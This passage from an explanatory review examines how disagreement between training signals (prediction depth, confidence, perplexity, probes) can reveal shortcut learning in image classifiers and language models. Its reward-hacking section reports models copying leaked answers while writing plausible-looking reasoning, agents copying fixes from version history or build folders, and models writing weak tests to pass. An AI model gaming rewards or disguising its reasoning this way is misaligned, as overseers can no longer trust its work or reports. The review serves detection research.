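# Disagreement between internal signals as an early warning of shortcut learning

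## What is shortcut learning, and which signals could reveal it?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model scores well by following a rule other than the one its designers wanted. The rule works on the training data and on similar test data, but fails when some incidental feature of those data is missing. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the term its usual meaning and collected early cases in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. One classifier labelled cows correctly on grass but failed when they were elsewhere. Another seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans, but it had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and based its predictions on how common pneumonia was there.

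A *shortcut* is a way of scoring well on training or test data that relies on an incidental feature instead of performing the intended task, so it fails when that feature is absent. The *intended solution* is the one the designers had in mind, and it works with or without the feature. An input feature is *spurious* if it predicts the label only in the training data, and *core* if it predicts the label wherever the task comes up.

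*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three other definitions of a shortcut: a feature that fails on changed data, a feature with no causal link to the label, and a feature that tiny adversarial edits can break. The first is the most direct to test in an experiment, and work on detection mostly relies on it. Li and colleagues also prove, under their own comparative definition, that if a task has a core feature, every model with accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has some shortcut relative to that feature. A definition that broad is little help in diagnosing a model, so it is more useful to ask which feature the model relies on and how much of its score depends on that feature.

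### Two cases

The standard image example is Waterbirds, a data set for telling waterbirds from landbirds, made by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of places. Only 240 of its 4,795 training images show a bird against the wrong kind of background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a common image network on data of this kind. Its accuracy was 73.8% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, compared with 38.4% for a network trained without any mismatched images. Both networks scored about 94% when the birds were shown on plain grey, so they could recognise the birds but were misled by the backgrounds.

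Newer image models are still prone to shortcut learning. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) put a simple classifier on top of CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used models that match images with text. After training on images whose background always matched the class, worst-group accuracy was 24.5% with CLIP and 21.9% with SigLIP 2. Models can learn to rely on backgrounds because backgrounds help predict the class. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), networks trained on backgrounds alone reached about 40–50% accuracy on ordinary images, where guessing gives 11%.

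In the second case, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025, *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on hard maths problems, each preceded by its correct answer disguised as a problem ID. The model learned to copy the ID. Its *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, still looked like ordinary problem solving, and in one example it contained a mistake that happened to lead to the leaked number. When the researchers removed the leak or replaced it with a wrong number, the model failed.

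Leaks also occur by accident. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training software agents, describes a model that encountered a bug in the Django web framework, found the official fix in the project's version history and applied it. In another environment, a model found the code it was supposed to write in a leftover build folder and copied it.

### Why accuracy does not separate the two solutions

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a toy task, telling stars from moons. In their training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Moons are also smaller, so a model can classify every image correctly by shape, by position or by counting white pixels. All three rules score the same on a test set with the same regularities. The network they trained relied on position, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer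 matched the label.

The general name for this is *underspecification*. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They trained one image network 50 times, changing only the random starting point. Accuracy on the ordinary test set averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of which of the 50 networks would be more accurate on such corrupted images.

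Sometimes using a shortcut makes a model more accurate on the available data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have used information that the photograph lacks, in which case the most accurate possible model on those data would have to use the ink.

*Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) gives perhaps the cleanest demonstration of shortcut learning. The researchers stacked two small pictures so that the bottom one was the intended object and the top one happened to predict the label perfectly. With an easy handwritten digit above an item of clothing, the network scored 99.95% on held-out data but 50.75%, about chance, once the researchers blanked the top half. With a harder photograph on top, the network scored 99.12% on held-out data and 98.95% with the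 top half blanked, so the network that relied on the shortcut had the slightly higher held-out accuracy.

### When the score is a reward

Language models often train on a reward instead of a label. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several attempts at each problem. A program compares each final answer with a stored one, or runs the code against tests, and typically gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the better-scoring attempts more likely, repeating this over thousands of problems. The basic version doesn't check the reasoning, so any method that leads to a pass becomes more likely, including copying.

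The score that training uses is the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the score that a flawless grader would give. *Reward hacking* means earning high proxy reward through a flaw in that reward, without doing the task, so it is the reinforcement-learning form of a shortcut. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, write the condition down for a task *x* and a submitted solution *a*:

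R(x, a) ≥ τ_R and R\*(x, a) ≤ τ_G

R is the proxy reward, R\* is the true reward, and the two τ values are thresholds. For one set of programs, a solution counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones. Solutions that scored between 0.1 and 0.8 on the complete tests formed a separate class, because ordinary careless mistakes can also make a program fail hidden tests.

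*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) contains a small example of shortcut learning. The model must use a table to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, which gives a twelve-digit answer, but the checker checks only the last pair. An answer with only that pair correct therefore earns the same reward as a fully correct one.

In a laboratory, researchers can compute both the training reward and the true reward and see whether they diverge. *VeriGate* (2026) reports a case in which a model was trained on scores that a second model gave its reasoning steps. Those scores rose rapidly while the measured correctness of its final answers stayed nearly flat. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the problems were so hard that correctness stayed near zero for every method in the comparison. Outside the laboratory, developers usually don't have the true reward, and would train on it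 if they did, so they need other signals to detect a divergence.

### What each signal measures

*Accuracy* is the share of answers that match the stored labels. *Confidence* is the probability a model gives its own answer. For an image classifier, that is simply the largest of its class probabilities. *Entropy* takes in the whole distribution over answers: it is −Σ p log p, summed over the options, and it is zero when one option has all the probability. Two models can agree on confidence and differ on entropy. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 give an entropy of 0.97 bits, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give 1.37 bits. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, logs both quantities at every training step, along with the loss, the size of the gradient and how far the weights have moved. ("OOD", out of distribution, refers to data unlike the training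 data.)

For a language model that reasons before it answers, confidence is harder to pin down. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, cut the reasoning off at successive points and compare several measures:

- the likelihood of the correct answer
- the share of repeated samples that agree
- the model's probability that its answer would pass the checker
- a number that the model states in words
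- the entropy of the distribution where the answer begins

These are different quantities, and they do not behave alike.

*Perplexity* measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For an answer Y of T tokens (the word fragments that language models process) after a prompt X, it is

PPL(Y | X) = exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | X, y_<t) )

which is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product is 0.648, the cube root of that is 0.865, and the perplexity is 1/0.865, or about 1.16. Now suppose it gives three tokens of the prompt 0.2, 0.1 and 0.25. The product is 0.005, the cube root 0.171, and the perplexity about 5.8. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model predicted every token with certainty. Unlike confidence, perplexity applies to any text, including a prompt or a reference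 answer that the model never produced. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, use this to compare the answer with the full text around it.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as the type of bird or the truth of a statement, from a model's internal activations. A probe can show that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) analysed a probe for truthfulness in a nine-billion-parameter model and switched off sets of internal features. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs. Switching off the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and switching off random ones flipped 1%.

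Some training records are more specific than accuracy. Murali and colleagues use *prediction depth*, the earliest layer after which the answer from a simple classifier applied to each layer stops changing. For easy inputs, the answer settles in early layers.

### Why a disagreement might mean something

If a model does the task as intended, many of these measurements have a common cause. Better problem solving raises both the proxy reward and the true reward, and confidence in an answer grows as the reasoning supports it. A shortcut can raise one measurement without raising the other. For example, a leaked answer makes a model confident before its reasoning supports that answer.

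Disagreement between two signals is evidence of shortcut learning if the signals move together under the intended solution and the shortcut affects them unequally. If the first condition fails, disagreement will also flag models that learned the intended solution. If the second fails, the shortcut will go undetected. Both conditions need to be tested experimentally for each pair of signals.

Signals sometimes separate before a model improves. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) follows small language models in which an internal component forms well before the ability that depends on it. Similarly, in grokking, test accuracy rises long after training accuracy is perfect.

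| Pair of signals | Studied by | What the pattern is supposed to mean |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy, but predictions that settle in very early layers | Murali and colleagues | The model relies on a suspiciously easy feature |
| Accuracy, and the recent course of confidence and entropy | Monin | Accuracy on clean data will soon fall behind |
| Probe reading and the model's output | Kirichenko and colleagues | The core feature is present, but the answer follows another one |
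| Perplexity of the answer and of the full text | Yan and colleagues | The model is recalling a memorised answer |
| Reward from shortened reasoning and from the full text | Wang and colleagues | The written reasoning did not produce the answer |
| Confidence early and late in the reasoning | Zhang and colleagues | The model settled on its answer in advance |
| Judgement of correctness and prediction of the grader's verdict | Beigi and colleagues | The model can tell where grader and task differ |
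| Internal component and visible ability | Howe | A real ability is on its way |

In the two rows about reasoning, the warning sign is the lack of a gap between early and late reward or confidence. These values start low and rise when the model reasons its way to an answer, but are high from the start when it copies one.

### The counterfactual test

To test whether any of these patterns works, researchers need to know which cases are shortcuts. Most label cases with a *counterfactual test*, in which they remove or change the suspected shortcut and check whether the model still succeeds. For images, they grey out the background or blank the top half. For leaked answers, Zhang and colleagues delete the hint and rerun the model, while Wang and colleagues use a stricter test, substituting a wrong hint. If the flaw is in the grader, researchers rescore the same answer with a repaired grader.

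This is much stronger evidence than any disagreement between signals, but someone must think of the background, the ID or the bug in the grader before they can remove it. The indirect signals are therefore of interest mainly for shortcuts that nobody has thought of yet.

The labels can also be wrong. A model that copies a leaked answer to a problem it could have solved anyway still succeeds without the leak, so it is labelled honest. Removing a feature can also introduce a new cue. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that when the top half of an image contains a handwritten 0 or 1, blanking that half makes it look more like a 1, which has fewer white pixels. A drop in accuracy on images with unusual backgrounds need not come from the backgrounds. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined a benchmark that sorts animal photographs into an easy set and a hard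 set, which is meant to test unusual backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set, but the share they traced to the background was almost the same, 6.23% and 7.26%. Many of the other errors were confusions between similar animals.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as hacking. In *SimHack* (2026), the prompt mentions a test function without showing it, and the model can write its own. Writing a weak test counts as hacking even if the model's solution to the problem is correct. Beigi and colleagues would classify the same response as honest because it passes the complete tests. Detection scores from the two approaches are therefore not directly comparable.

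### Detecting and forecasting

Detecting a shortcut means establishing that a model is using one now, while forecasting means predicting that one will appear or that one already in use will start to do damage. Monin separates the two, noting that knowing a network has begun to use a spurious feature does not tell anyone when its accuracy on clean data will suffer. In Monin's experiment, a single coloured pixel gives away the label. In many runs, accuracy with the pixel and accuracy without it rise together for a good while before diverging. The forecaster must predict whether a gap of more than five percentage points will open between them within 200 steps and persist for most of the 90 steps after it opens.

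When Li and colleagues trained a network on coloured digits, it relied mainly on colour at first and on the digit itself later. An early alarm about colour would have correctly detected the shortcut but poorly predicted the final model's behaviour. *SimHack* makes its forecast even earlier, before reinforcement learning starts, by sampling the model up to 1,024 times on each problem and counting how often it already hacks.

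*AUROC*, a common score for detection, is the chance that a detector ranks a random shortcut case above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026), a measure of how early a model commits to its final answer scored 0.878 at separating school maths prompts with a hint from those without. This comparison doesn't test whether the model used the hint, which is harder to label. A value far below 0.5 means that the detector ranks cases backwards. Zhang and colleagues tested the likelihood of the correct answer as a detector. It scored 0.947 when the maths prompts leaked that answer, but 0.100 when the flaw was a grader that also accepted any multiple of 5, because that shortcut led away from the correct answer.

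*F1* measures a detector's yes-or-no verdicts once a threshold is set. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of alarms that are right, and recall, the share of shortcut cases that the detector catches. If 50 cases are shortcuts and a detector flags 60 cases, 40 of them correctly, precision is 0.67, recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.73. F1 depends on how common shortcuts are in the test set. If they make up half of it, a detector can score 0.67 just by flagging every case.

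Forecasts need two further measures. *Lead time* is the number of training steps between a warning and the event it warns of. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of cases without the event in which the detector still warns. Howe shows that a warning can rank models well but give little lead time. Across 30 training runs, two warnings each predicted which models would acquire an ability sooner with a rank correlation of 0.977. The warning based on an internal component came a median of 975 steps ahead, while the one based on the training loss came 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way.

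False-alarm rates also need care because the unit being counted varies. Howe counts whole training runs, and a run counts as a false alarm if it contains even one mistaken alarm. Monin calculates the share of moments within each run at which the forecaster wrongly warns, then averages over runs. A forecaster that is wrong at only a few moments per hundred can still raise at least one false alarm in most long runs.

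## Can a classifier's training record reveal a shortcut before its accuracy falls?

Besides accuracy, a classifier's training record can include how quickly the network fitted each example, how many layers it needed for each answer, and how its confidence changed from step to step. Most attempts to find shortcuts in this record rely on the idea that networks learn shortcuts early in training and compute them in their first few layers. If that is right, the record should show a shortcut while accuracy on ordinary test data still looks fine.

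### Why shortcuts tend to come first

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, tested when a spurious feature does harm. They coloured handwritten digits so that the colour matched the digit in 99% of training images, then measured accuracy on images where colour and digit were unrelated. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3%, compared with 96.4% for a network trained without the correlation. When they trained a network to name the colour instead, making the digit the spurious feature, it scored 99.97%, so the correlation did essentially no damage. They found the same pattern in blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs of objects. A correlation between object and corruption cut accuracy at naming the object from 80.0% to 22.7%, but accuracy at naming the corruption fell only from 99.6% to 98.3%.

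Nam and colleagues concluded that a spurious feature does harm only if it is easier to learn than the core feature. In the harmful cases, the training loss on images that fitted the spurious correlation dropped quickly towards zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose at first and fell only once the other loss was nearly zero. In the harmless cases, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable. The diverging losses are a clear disagreement between two training signals, but plotting them requires knowing which images are the exceptions.

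"Easier to learn" also needs a measure of its own, or the claim is circular. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, take one from the theory of very wide networks. In that theory a fixed matrix K, the neural tangent kernel, describes how much a training step on one image changes the network's output on another. With a squared-error loss, the error shrinks at a separate rate along each eigenvector v_i of K:

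⟨v_i, Y − f⟩ = exp(−ηλ_i t) ⟨v_i, Y⟩

Here Y is the labels, f the network's outputs, η the learning rate, t the training time and λ_i the eigenvalue. Suppose ηλ_i is 0.01 for a pattern tied to the background and 0.001 for a pattern tied to the bird. After 300 steps, 5% of the error remains along the background pattern, compared with 74% along the bird pattern.

Lim and colleagues prove that, for a linear network and data that form clusters of comparable size in feature space, patterns from clusters with more examples have larger eigenvalues. In a data set like Waterbirds, nearly all the examples belong to clusters where bird and background match, so the network should fit those first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) contains a similar theorem, which applies early in training if the spurious feature is common in the data and stronger than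 the core feature. Neither proof shows that networks always learn shortcuts first.

### Measuring depth with nearest neighbours

The claim about layers has its own measure, prediction depth, which Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) introduced in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. It works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the network and store the activations after each of a series of layers, including the raw input and the final output.
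2. Run the image in question through the network. At each layer, find the 30 training images whose activations are closest to its own, and let them vote on the class.
3. Compare each vote with the network's final answer. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every vote, up to the last layer, matches that answer.

Suppose the network's final answer is "waterbird", and the votes from layer 0 to layer 5 are landbird, waterbird, landbird, waterbird, waterbird, waterbird. The depth is 3. The waterbird vote at layer 1 doesn't count, because the vote changed back to landbird at layer 2.

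The measure gives similar results when the researchers retrain a network from a different random start. It also ranks data sets in a plausible order of difficulty, with the smallest depths for pictures of clothing and the largest for a 100-class photograph collection. On average, the network learns images with a small depth earlier in training, so the layer record and the time record mostly agree, at least on the ordinary image sets that Baldock and colleagues used.

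However, they also found that shallow predictions are more likely to be correct than deep ones. On ordinary data, a small depth is a good sign because it usually means that the image is typical of its class. It is suspicious only when combined with other evidence.

One possible warning sign is a difference between an image's prediction depth when it is in the training set and when it is left out. Baldock and colleagues measured both by training 250 networks on different random subsets of the data. Some images had a small depth when left out and a large one when included. The networks quickly and consistently put these images in a class, nearly always the wrong one, and had difficulty learning the right class even when given the label. For example, they classified birds photographed in flight against a blue sky as aeroplanes. One would expect this pattern from images on which a shortcut gives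 the wrong answer, but mislabelled images produce it too.

### What depth plots showed in 2023

Murali and colleagues used prediction depth to detect shortcuts. They call a spurious feature harmful for a given model if breaking its link with the label in the training data would make the task harder for that model. Whether a feature is harmful therefore depends on the model as well as the data. In one of their illustrations, the position of a white patch indicates whether a digit is odd or even. A fully connected network can use this shortcut, but a network that processes image patches without using their position can't.

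Their stacked-picture experiment fits the definition. The handwritten digits had a mean depth of 2.2, the clothing 3.9 and the photographs 6.8. With clothing as the core feature, blanking out the digit reduced accuracy to about chance, while blanking out the photograph barely changed it. Depth therefore predicted which of the two spurious features the network would use, and held-out accuracy did not.

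The prediction was much less reliable when the depths were close. In another version, the spurious feature was whether a picture had a white patch (mean depth 1.1), and the core feature was a digit (mean depth 2.2). Over four training runs, accuracy without the spurious feature averaged 68.78%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Some networks relied on the patch and others on the digit, depending on the random start.

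In these experiments the researchers knew both features and could measure each alone. A detector would have to rely on the depths in a single network trained on suspect data. Murali and colleagues trained one network on handwritten Japanese characters and another on the same characters with a white patch whose position indicated the class. Mean depth was 5.25 without the patch and 1.06 with it. On characters without the patch, the network trained with it scored about 8%, compared with 10% for guessing and about 98% for the other network.

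The most realistic test was detecting a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors treat this condition by inserting a drain, so many of the positive images show patients who already have one. The trained network had an AUROC of 0.94 when the sick patients had drains and 0.74 when they did not, with the same healthy patients in both comparisons. After the first epoch (one pass through the training data), a plot of how many images settled at each depth had peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88, and the first two barely changed afterwards. Heat maps of the regions that influenced the early layers highlighted drains and other irrelevant marks.

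A half-trained network often gives no clear answer, which would make depth meaningless early in training. Murali and colleagues therefore left the depth undefined if the neighbours' vote in any of the last three layers was within 0.1 of an even split. Many images started with an undefined depth and slowly moved to layer 88 during training. The images classified by easy features produced a suspicious early peak, which was visible within two epochs in all of the researchers' data sets.

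This is good evidence that a strong shortcut is visible early in training, but weaker evidence that the method would work as a warning. The researchers judged the plots by eye and set no threshold for how large or how shallow a peak must be to indicate a shortcut. They found the X-ray peaks suspicious because radiologists find the diagnosis hard, and such outside knowledge isn't available for every task. A digit classifier that doesn't use a shortcut also has a mean depth of about 2, because the task is easy.

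In a cow-or-bird task where 90% of the training images had the expected background, the depth plot peaked at the first layer, and accuracy was 59.9% on test images with the backgrounds swapped. As a useful control, balancing the backgrounds moved the plot towards later layers and raised accuracy to 80.2%. But a developer who sees only one plot has no balanced version to compare it with. The method still needs a blind trial on many networks, some with shortcuts and some without, to count false alarms and missed shortcuts.

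### Methods that depend on the shortcut coming first

Two well-known training methods use the record of early training to correct a shortcut without identifying it. They work only if the network's early mistakes fall on examples where the shortcut fails, so their successes and failures test whether that record can reveal a shortcut.

*Learning from Failure* trains two networks side by side. The first uses a modified loss that puts extra weight on examples it already gets right, which pushes it further towards whatever is easy. The second trains on the same examples with the weight

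W = L_B / (L_B + L_D)

where L_B is the biased network's loss on the example and L_D is the other network's loss. Suppose the biased network gives the correct label of an exception a probability of 0.1 and the other network gives it 0.5. The losses are 2.30 and 0.69, and the weight is 0.77. For an image that fits the correlation, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.6, the weight is only 0.09. The second network therefore learns mainly from the images on which the two disagree in this particular direction.

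This raised accuracy on images with no correlation between colour and digit from 35.3% to 63.4% when colours matched digits in 99.5% of training images, and from 77.6% to 85.4% when they matched in 95%.

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler procedure. It trains a network for a limited number of steps, collects the training examples that the network misclassifies, and trains a final network on data that repeats those examples many times. The first network has to stop training early because it may otherwise fit every example and leave no errors to collect. On four image and text tasks, the method raised accuracy on the worst group by an average of 16.2 percentage points, which closed 75% of the gap to a method that uses the group label of every training example. Overall accuracy fell by 4.2 points.

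The method does need some group labels. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping time and the amount of repetition by checking worst-group accuracy on a small validation set with group labels, and they found this essential. The early mistakes can replace group labels on thousands of training images, but someone must still have noticed the shortcut and labelled a few hundred examples of it. This seriously limits the method for shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

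Early mistakes also have other causes. When Baldock and colleagues randomised 40% of the labels in an image set, the network at first assigned the mislabelled images to their original classes and learned the false labels later. A list of early errors from such data would contain many mislabelled images along with any exceptions to a shortcut.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, looked for cases where the approach breaks down. They built artificial data from strings of +1s and −1s, with one rule on some positions as the core feature and a simpler rule on other positions as the spurious one. This let them set the difficulty of each rule and how often the two agreed. They used two types of rule:

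- A *parity* rule multiplies all the relevant entries together. Knowing some of them is no help without the rest, so the network learns the rule all at once. A simple parity comes well before a complex one, and the training record has two distinct phases.
- A *staircase* rule adds up x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on, and takes the sign of the total. The network can learn it one step at a time, so it makes progress on the core rule and the spurious rule simultaneously.

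Qiu and colleagues argue that staircases model real data better than parities do, because their learning curves look more like those of real tasks. They tested whether *Just Train Twice* and a related method could identify the examples where the two rules conflicted. They scored this with the Jaccard index, the number of examples in both the flagged set and the true set divided by the number in either. If the two sets are equally large, a score of 0.5 means that two thirds of the flagged examples are right. The methods did well on parities, but on staircases and a harder set of stacked pictures, the best score at any stopping time was below 0.5, and training on the flagged examples did not improve worst-group accuracy.

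They conclude that the usual benchmarks favor these methods, because the spurious features in them are much simpler than the core features, which is the condition under which the methods work. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves for one simple task that a spurious feature can eventually suppress the core one. It also notes that the assumption behind *Just Train Twice* has lacked a theoretical justification.

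### A shortcut that is learned late

The kernel analysis by Lim and colleagues contains a more direct counterexample. To apply their theory to real networks, they define the *availability* of a labelling g as

A(K, g) = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

Here g lists the label, +1 or −1, that a rule would give each training image, and ‖K‖ is the overall size of the kernel matrix. Availability is high if a training step on one image tends to move the model's outputs for other images with the same label in the same direction, which makes the rule quick to learn. Researchers can compute availability for the true labels and for a suspected shortcut, and compare the two throughout training.

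The shortcut usually had the higher availability, as expected. On coloured digits, the difference after 1,000 steps was 0.098, with a spread of 0.013 over five runs. On Waterbirds, it was only 0.015, with a spread of 0.045. The Waterbirds result is also less independent than it looks, because the researchers chose the "shortcut" labels by inspecting what the trained network predicted for most images in each group. We would expect that network to learn those labels easily.

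They then made the birds in Waterbirds 40% smaller and trained a network from scratch. Its final test predictions were closer to those of a rule based only on the background than to the true labels, so it had learned a shortcut. Yet early in training, it learned the background rule more slowly than the true labels, and the rule's availability was consistently lower.

The explanation was a second shortcut. Most of the training images show landbirds, so the network began by calling everything a landbird, which is right about 78% of the time. The true labels agree with "always landbird" more often than the background rule does, so the true labels seemed easier to learn than the background rule. The network came to rely on the background rule later, because it fits 95% of the training labels. Anyone who ranked the candidate rules by how early the network learned them would have wrongly ruled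 out the background as a shortcut. Lim and colleagues did not measure prediction depth in this experiment, and a depth plot might have looked different. But the result contradicts Murali and colleagues' starting assumption about timing.

Pretraining, meaning earlier training on a large general data set, can also reverse the order of difficulty. In a dogs-and-cats task where fur colour was the spurious feature, a network trained from scratch learned colour more easily and relied on it. A network already trained on many dogs and cats learned the true labels more easily and relied mostly on those. This is encouraging for accuracy, since most networks in use today are pretrained. It also means that a reading from one network doesn't carry over to another with the same architecture and task.

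The early phase also doesn't determine how training will end, since two runs that both start by relying on colour can end up relying on it to different degrees. Li and colleagues found that smaller training batches reduced their network's reliance on colour, while adding random noise to the images increased it.

### Forecasting the fall

*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) gives a further reason why finding a shortcut is not enough to forecast its damage. In its simple mathematical model, a shortcut can correlate with the label in training without the trained solution adopting it. A solution that does adopt it can be harmless on one test set and fail on another. No training record shows what the test data will be like, so a forecast has to assume a particular kind.

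In Monin's coloured-pixel experiment, the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the clean test images deliberately leave out the pixel. The network is a very small convolutional one, trained for up to 12,000 steps on batches of 50 images. When trained on clean images, it reaches at least 95% accuracy, so it can learn the intended solution.

At every step, Monin records nine quantities, none of which requires clean images:

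- the loss and the accuracy on the current batch
- the size of the gradient
- the size of the weights, how far they moved in the last step, and how far they have moved since the start
- the mean confidence, the mean confidence on correct answers, and the mean entropy

For each quantity, the forecaster receives the current value and the mean, standard deviation and slope over the last 100 steps. A logistic regression turns a weighted sum of these 36 inputs into the probability that accuracy on clean images will fall persistently more than five points behind within the next 200 steps. Monin trained it on equal numbers of moments shortly before such a fall and moments well before one, so guessing gives 0.50. The table shows the share of correct forecasts on held-out runs, on two further batches of runs with the same architecture, and on a small fully connected network that was not used in training.

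| Inputs to the forecaster | Held-out runs | Two further batches | Different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine quantities, full history | 0.74 | 0.72, 0.71 | 0.58 |
| All nine, mean over the window | 0.71 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.61 |
| All nine, current value only | 0.63 | 0.61, 0.63 | – |
| Full history without loss and accuracy | 0.71 | 0.69, 0.67 | – |
| Confidence and entropy only | 0.66 | 0.67, 0.64 | 0.65 |
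| Weights and gradients only | 0.65 | 0.63, 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Number of training steps only | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |

The training record does contain a modest signal. A forecaster given only the step number does no better than chance, so the signal doesn't come simply from falls tending to happen at a certain stage of training. Batch accuracy is a more plausible source. Averaged over 100 batches of 50 images, it has a sampling error of at most 0.7 percentage points, so it is a fairly precise running measure of accuracy. But removing both loss and accuracy lowered performance by only three to four points. Monin points out that confidence and entropy still carry some of the same information, but forecasts from weights and gradients alone also did better than chance.

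Including history helped most by reducing false alarms, which Monin measured on runs where accuracy on clean images never fell behind. Using only current values, the forecaster wrongly predicted a fall at 75–82% of moments. This dropped to 9–13% with the mean over the window, and to 3% with all four numbers. A plausible reason is that a network about to fail and one that has learned the task well can both have low loss and high confidence at a given moment, but differ in how they got there.

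On the new architecture (last column of the table), the full forecaster was barely better than chance, and the one that used weights and gradients was well below chance. Weights and gradients depend on the size and structure of the network, so a value that was a warning sign in one architecture may be normal in the other. Confidence and entropy mean the same thing in both, and the forecaster restricted to them scored 0.65, almost as high as on the original architecture. But all 49 runs in this test ended in a fall in accuracy, so the test can't measure false alarms on the new architecture.

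### What the selection of runs leaves out

The forecaster receives no clean images, but Monin used them to decide which runs to give it. The main results include only runs that reached 75% accuracy on the training task, later showed a persistent fall, and lasted at least 500 steps before the fall.

Every moment in the balanced test comes from a run whose accuracy eventually fell, so the 0.74 measures only how well the forecaster can tell *when* a fall is near, given that one is coming. A developer would first ask whether a fall is coming at all, and only the false-alarm test provides evidence on that. That test included 84 runs from the original batch but only 6 and 10 from the two further batches.

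The other limit is that the forecaster has little or no history to use if a network adopts the shortcut almost immediately. By the reasoning of Murali and colleagues, these should be the easiest and most harmful shortcuts. A single pixel is a faint cue, and Lim and colleagues found that smaller patches had lower availability, which may be why so many of Monin's runs adopted the shortcut slowly. Depth plots may therefore be better suited to shortcuts that appear at once, and forecasts to those that take over gradually. Nobody seems to have tried both methods on the same runs.

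A developer would also need clean data, meaning images without the shortcut, to train such a forecaster, because the training requires knowing when accuracy fell in past runs. But a developer who can produce such images can simply measure accuracy on them. The forecaster would be useful only if it could learn from known shortcuts and then warn about unknown ones. Monin leaves that to future work, along with larger models and shortcuts that are only partly correlated with the label.

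### Estimating accuracy without labels

Another approach estimates a model's current accuracy on a new kind of data instead of making a forecast. It needs examples of the new data but not their labels. Monin cites two versions, one by Garg and colleagues and one by Baek and colleagues.

Garg and colleagues estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. Using labelled data similar to the training data, they set a confidence threshold so that the share of answers above it equals the model's accuracy on that data. For example, if the model is right 90% of the time and 90% of its answers have a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If only 60% of its answers on new data are above 0.7, its estimated accuracy there is 60%. Baek and colleagues instead train several networks and count how often pairs of them give the same answer on the new data. Agreement and accuracy often decline together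 regularly enough that accuracy can be calculated from agreement.

Both versions rely on models becoming less confident, or disagreeing more, when they are wrong. With a shortcut, this may not happen. A bird classifier that has learned to look at backgrounds can misclassify waterbirds in a forest just as confidently as before, because the forest background is easy to recognize. Other networks trained on the same images will probably have learned the same rule and give the same wrong answer, so under either version the estimate stays high while accuracy collapses.

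No formula can always estimate a network's accuracy correctly from the training data, the network and new, unlabelled images alone, because accuracy also depends on the intended task. In the star-and-moon task that Geirhos and colleagues used, shape and position both predict the label perfectly in training. Suppose a network relies on position and is given new images in which the two conflict. It gets all of them wrong if the intended task was to recognise shapes, and all of them right if the task was to recognise positions. The training data, the network and the new images are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only those must return the same estimate. A correct estimate needs more information about the intended task, such as a few labels or an assumption about which features matter.

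Comparing networks' answers can still help when neither feature is much easier to learn than the other. In Murali and colleagues' experiment with the white patch and the digit, some networks relied on the patch and others on the digit, so they should often disagree on images where the two conflict. In the experiment with a digit above an item of clothing, accuracy without the digit was close to chance and varied by only about three points between runs. Those networks had apparently all taken the shortcut, so comparing their answers would probably not have exposed it.

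## What does it mean when a probe and the model's answers disagree?

Accuracy and confidence describe only what comes out of a network. A probe works on the activations in between, so it can show that a network contains the information for the right answer and still gives a different one. Training a linear probe for the type of bird in a photograph takes three steps:

1. Run labelled photographs through the network, leaving its weights unchanged, and store the activations h of one layer.
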